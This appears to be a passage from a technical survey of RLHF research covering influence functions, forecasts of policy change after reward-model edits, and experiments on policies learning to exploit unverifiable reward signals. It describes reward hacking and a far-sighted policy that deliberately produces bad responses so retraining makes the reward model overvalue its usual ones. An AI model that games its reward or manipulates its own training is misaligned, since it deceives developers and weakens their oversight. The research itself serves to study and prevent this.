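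The method also found errors in the original labels, consistent with *SEAL*'s evidence of doubtful labels in Anthropic's data. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 labels it rated most harmful to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. These results show that the estimates rank comparisons usefully, but measuring how often the predicted sign is right for one response's score would require retraining the model with and without individual comparisons.

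Different approximations can also give different results. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, compared influence functions with a version that sets H to the identity matrix, which gives the earlier condition for a single gradient step. On a billion-parameter reward model, agreement between the two methods was strong for the most harmful examples but close to chance for the most helpful ones. Removing the 10% of examples that influence functions ranked as most harmful raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant.

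Some of the error comes from the formula itself, which assumes that training has reached an optimum and that retraining would start from the final weights. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) identifies both assumptions as large sources of error. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. On average they did, but the results varied widely. With the best method, the target sentences made up as many as 86% of the ten most influential sentences for one grammatical pattern, but at most 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". A keyword search found the reflexive-pronoun sentences every time.

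The sign of an influence can also change during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to list the properties of animals and plants. The example "dog" helped the network learn about sparrows while it was learning to tell animals from plants, but hindered this later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" showed a similar pattern. Lee and colleagues used a Bayesian influence function, which is minus the covariance between an example's loss and the quantity of interest, over a distribution of plausible parameters. This is the earlier formula for posterior means, applied to a judgment with a very small weight, and it doesn't require inverting H.

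### When the policy can shift the reward model

Many developers retrain the reward model repeatedly on responses from the current policy. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, use influence functions to find what a policy could gain by anticipating this retraining. If the reward model refits fully after every change in the policy, a far-sighted policy should act as if response y earned

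r(y) + ḡ · I(y).

Here I(y) is the influence that training on y has on the reward model's parameters, and ḡ is the average gradient of the reward over the policy's responses. The second term, which standard RLHF algorithms ignore, measures how much training on y would raise the policy's average reward.

Gauthier and colleagues regard this term as protective. If the reward model overestimates a response, feedback on that response will usually lower its score, so a far-sighted policy has less reason to exploit the error. A short-sighted policy exploits it anyway, and by the time retraining corrects the error, the policy may already be exploiting another. They call the resulting failure alignment collapse.

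The protection is not guaranteed, however. If U(y) is the true value of y and g_y is the gradient of its reward, then under a squared loss the extra term equals

−(r(y) − U(y)) · ḡᵀH⁻¹g_y.

Since ḡ and g_y differ, this term can be positive even when the reward model overestimates y. Suppose the reward is a weight w times one feature, with w = 1 and H = 1. The policy nearly always produces responses with a feature value of 1, which get a reward of 1 and have a true value of 1. A rare response with a feature value of −1 gets a reward of −1 but has a true value of −3. Feedback on it would lower its reward by raising w, which would also raise the reward of the usual responses. The extra term is +2, so the rare response has an effective reward of 1, the same as a usual response. The policy could gain by sometimes producing this bad response, because the resulting feedback would make the reward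 model overvalue the usual ones.

The method Gauthier and colleagues tested avoids this problem by replacing ḡ with g_y and H with the identity. The extra term then becomes −(r(y) − U(y)) · |g_y|², which always penalises overestimates. In a simulation with a small reward network, the penalty kept the policy close to the best response, while standard training drifted away from it. A larger reward network also prevented most of the drift.

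They also trained Llama-3.2-1B with the penalty, using the preferences of a frozen copy of the same model as the true ones. The resulting model beat standard training in 63% of untied comparisons on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering. Calculating this penalty requires the true preferences. A version that instead estimates the error from recent changes in the reward model won 55%.

In the simulation, H had a negative eigenvalue at all 81 checkpoints examined, so the influence formula's assumptions held at none of them. Even so, the corrections calculated with H⁻¹ and with the identity in its place pointed in nearly the same direction (average cosine similarity 0.96).

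### From samples to a forecast of the policy

A forecast of the policy needs no Hessian, because the developer can sample from the policy. Let f be any measurable property of a response, such as its length. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that KL-penalised training changes the average of f by exactly

Cov(f, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)],

where the covariance and the average are over the reference policy's responses. When β is large, this is close to Cov(f, r)/β. The two covariances can have different signs. In the earlier example in which most agreeing responses scored 2 but a fifth of them scored −10, agreement has a covariance of −0.1 with r but +1.2 with exp(r).

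Wang and colleagues apply the simpler formula to an edit of the reward model. They use the current policy in place of the reference policy, and the change in scores, Δr, in place of the reward. Their covariance predictor is

change in average f ≈ κ · average over prompts of Cov(f, Δr).

At the KL-penalised optimum, κ is 1/β. Early in training, it is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. Because κ is positive in both cases, the covariance determines the sign of the change.

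The second method, the price predictor, comes from the economics of supply. A feature's price is the average drop in a response's score when that feature is deleted. The method forecasts the change in f by multiplying the change in each feature's price by that feature's covariance with f and adding the results. The two predictors agree if the edit adds a fixed amount per unit of each listed feature and changes nothing else.

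### The experiment with implanted prices

Wang and colleagues tested both predictors on reward models that they had deliberately changed to reward certain signals more or less. Their setup comes from *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), which found that policies learn to produce whatever signals a reward model rewards but cannot verify, such as invented specifics. They started from six parent policies, all versions of Qwen3-1.7B that had already trained for 600 steps against a small reward model, the proxy.

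To change the reward for a feature, the researchers deleted it from copies of responses and trained a new reward model on the resulting pairs, with labels that favoured the original response more or less than the proxy did. They trained eight models this way, with different combinations of rewards for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of external resources. They trained a ninth model, the placebo, on the same 5,997 pairs with labels that reproduced the proxy's preferences.

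Each parent trained for 50 steps against the placebo and then branched into nine runs of 200 steps, one for each reward model, making 54 runs in total. Before these runs began, Wang and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every branching policy, scored the responses with all the reward models and fixed their forecasts.

Responses became extremely long in two of the eight treatments, both of which had raised the price of summaries and lowered the price of headers. By step 200, 48% and 30% of their responses reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, compared with 2% to 3% under the placebo. Following a rule set in advance, Wang and colleagues excluded these treatments from the main analysis. Including them would have raised the share explained by the covariance predictor only from 82% to 83%, but cut the price predictor's share from 50% to 15%.

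The six remaining treatments and four features gave 24 changes to forecast. The sign counts below cover only the 20 changes for which the forecast had the same sign for all six parents. The explained shares measure how well each method predicted the sizes of the changes in headers, list markers and length, with one κ per feature fitted to the same runs.

| | Covariance predictor | Price predictor |
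|---|---|---|
| Correct signs, steps 20–30 | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Correct signs, steps 160–200 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Response explained, steps 20–30 | 81% | 58% |
| Response explained, steps 160–200 | 82% | 50% |
| Length alone, steps 160–200 | 84% | 7% |

The perfect sign counts are less impressive than they look, because simply assuming that headers and list markers would increase if directly rewarded and decrease if directly penalized would have correctly predicted the signs of all 12 of their average changes by the end of training.

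Length was a harder test because it can't be deleted from a response and so has no price of its own. It rose in all six treatments. The covariance predictor forecast all six rises on average, while the price predictor forecast a fall in the two treatments that made headers less valuable. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in the reward for longer responses that their list of priced features did not capture.

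In a further test, the researchers kept κ fixed from the earlier runs and replaced the proxy with three reward models trained on more data, one of them built on a different language model. The covariance predictor got all seven stable signs right and explained 66% of the response, but it badly underestimated some changes. With one of these reward models, headers increased 3.5 times as much as forecast. When Wang and colleagues repeated the implant experiment with another training algorithm, GRPO, the predictor got all 22 stable signs right.

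The fitted values of κ were between 41 and 49, far below the value of 1/β = 200 that the small-edit formula gives for the optimum. As in the le Chatelier principle, the policy moved in the expected direction but stopped short of the optimum. When Wang and colleagues varied β, the response levelled off as if training included an extra penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

### Headers and lists as substitutes

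Wang and colleagues also measured how headers and list markers jointly affect the proxy's score, by deleting one or both from 18,537 responses. The table shows the average drop in score, in standard deviations. The gold reward, their stand-in for true quality, is the average score from two stronger reward models.

| Deletion | Proxy | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold text | 0.174 | 0.313 |
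| List markers | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| Both | 0.485 | 0.216 |

Deleting both features lowers the proxy score by 0.485, more than the 0.174 + 0.028 = 0.202 expected if they contributed to the score independently, because either feature can partly make up for the loss of the other. Adding headers to a response without list markers would raise its score by 0.485 − 0.028 = 0.457, but adding them to one with list markers raises it by only 0.174. The features are therefore substitutes under the proxy but complements under the gold reward.

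This interaction is between features of a response, not between the weights or scores in Topkis's theorem. It matters because the guarantee about policies with several features requires high values of those features to go together, and a reward under which the features are substitutes can violate that condition. The measurement suggests that developers should test for complementarity instead of assuming it, even for two kinds of formatting that usually appear together.

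However, when Wang and colleagues deleted both features, they also merged the lines of each list into one paragraph, which they did not do when deleting list markers alone. Some of the 0.485 may therefore be a penalty for dense paragraphs.

The training runs gave mixed evidence for the covariance formula. Headers and list markers were positively correlated in the policies' responses, so the formula predicts that a higher reward for either will increase both. Early in training, a higher reward for headers increased list markers by 0.27 standard deviations, but a higher reward for list markers reduced headers by 0.12. Both effects had faded by step 200.

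### When the forecast expires

The covariance predictor can also forecast changes in quality. Wang and colleagues define rent as the proxy's score minus the gold reward, so a rise in rent means the proxy increasingly overrates the policy's responses. The next table gives the covariance of rent with Δr, which they calculated before training, and the observed change in rent compared with the placebo.

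| Features with a higher price | Forecast covariance | Change, steps 20–30 | Change, steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers, summaries | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.070 |
| Headers, resource lists | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.100 |
| All four | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Headers, list markers | 0.001 | −0.006 | 0.160 |
| None | 0.000 | −0.008 | 0.106 |
| List markers, resource lists | −0.009 | −0.029 | 0.232 |

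Early in training, the forecast ranked the six edits almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 (1 would be the same order and −1 the reverse). By the end, the correlation was −0.77, and the edit with the best forecast had become the worst. A short training run would have been just as misleading, since the observed early and late rankings also had a correlation of −0.77.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the reversal. Some treated reward models had a wider spread of scores, which speeds up learning, but the reversal remained after they equalised the spread, and it also appeared under GRPO. The late rise in rent came almost entirely from a fall in the gold reward and lay outside the five features they measured. The rise was largest where the policy had moved furthest from its starting point, especially after cuts to the price of headers. In those treatments, headers fell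 two to three times as far as forecast.

They then ran a new experiment, raising and lowering the reward for formatting by equal amounts. The policy again moved further after a cut, but this time the gold reward did not fall in step with the distance, so distance alone does not explain the reversal. When they recalculated the covariance after 400 steps with the lower formatting reward, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled at β = 0.02 and changed sign at β = 0.005. Wang and colleagues do not know why it changed sign.

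The three real upgrades did not show this reversal. The forecast signs for rent and gold reward were all correct, and the ranking was the same at step 200. None of these upgrades lowered the price of headers, so they don't test the kind of edit that caused the most trouble. All the experiments used one 1.7-billion-parameter policy and one family of proxies. Wang and colleagues advise developers to track how far the policy has moved and to recalculate the covariance at a checkpoint.

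*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) avoids the small-change approximation by using policies already trained on other rewards. If a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, the closed form for the KL-penalised optimum implies that the new policy's log-ratio to the reference policy is the same weighted sum of the old policies' log-ratios, up to a constant for each prompt. PoEM estimates the weights by regression and combines the old policies with those weights. It also reports how much of the new reward the regression explains on fresh samples, so a developer can tell when the old policies are too different to be useful. When the new reward was a combination of old ones, PoEM recovered most of the reward gain from actual training.

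### Both links in one forecast

Min and colleagues' estimates stop at the reward model, and Wang and colleagues' forecasts start from an edited one, so neither tests the whole path from a judgment to the policy. The two formulas can be combined. A judgment with weight ε changes the score of response v by about ε · a · g_vᵀH⁻¹d. Substituting this for Δr gives

change in average f ≈ κ · ε · a · cᵀH⁻¹d,

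where c is the covariance of f with the gradient of the score, over the policy's responses to the prompt. To forecast the probability of one response, let f be 1 for that response and 0 for the others. For the opening example, with ε, β and κ all equal to 1, the results in percentage points are:

| Response | Forecast change in probability | Exact change |
|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 0 | −1.7 |
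| B (rejected) | −16.7 | −12.2 |
| C (never compared) | +16.7 | +13.9 |

The forecast correctly shows that probability moves from B to C and not to A, which the theorem about the score gap cannot show. The forecast does not predict whether A's probability rises or falls, because A's fall is a second-order effect.

The gap theorem applies even to feedback that nobody has given yet, but it predicts only the direction of a change. A forecast from measurements estimates the size of the change in any behaviour a developer can measure, though only for one edit and only near the policy that supplied the samples. Making and checking a forecast also takes little compute. Wang and colleagues used about 2,950 GPU-hours for their training runs, but under 100 for sampling, scoring and training the reward models.
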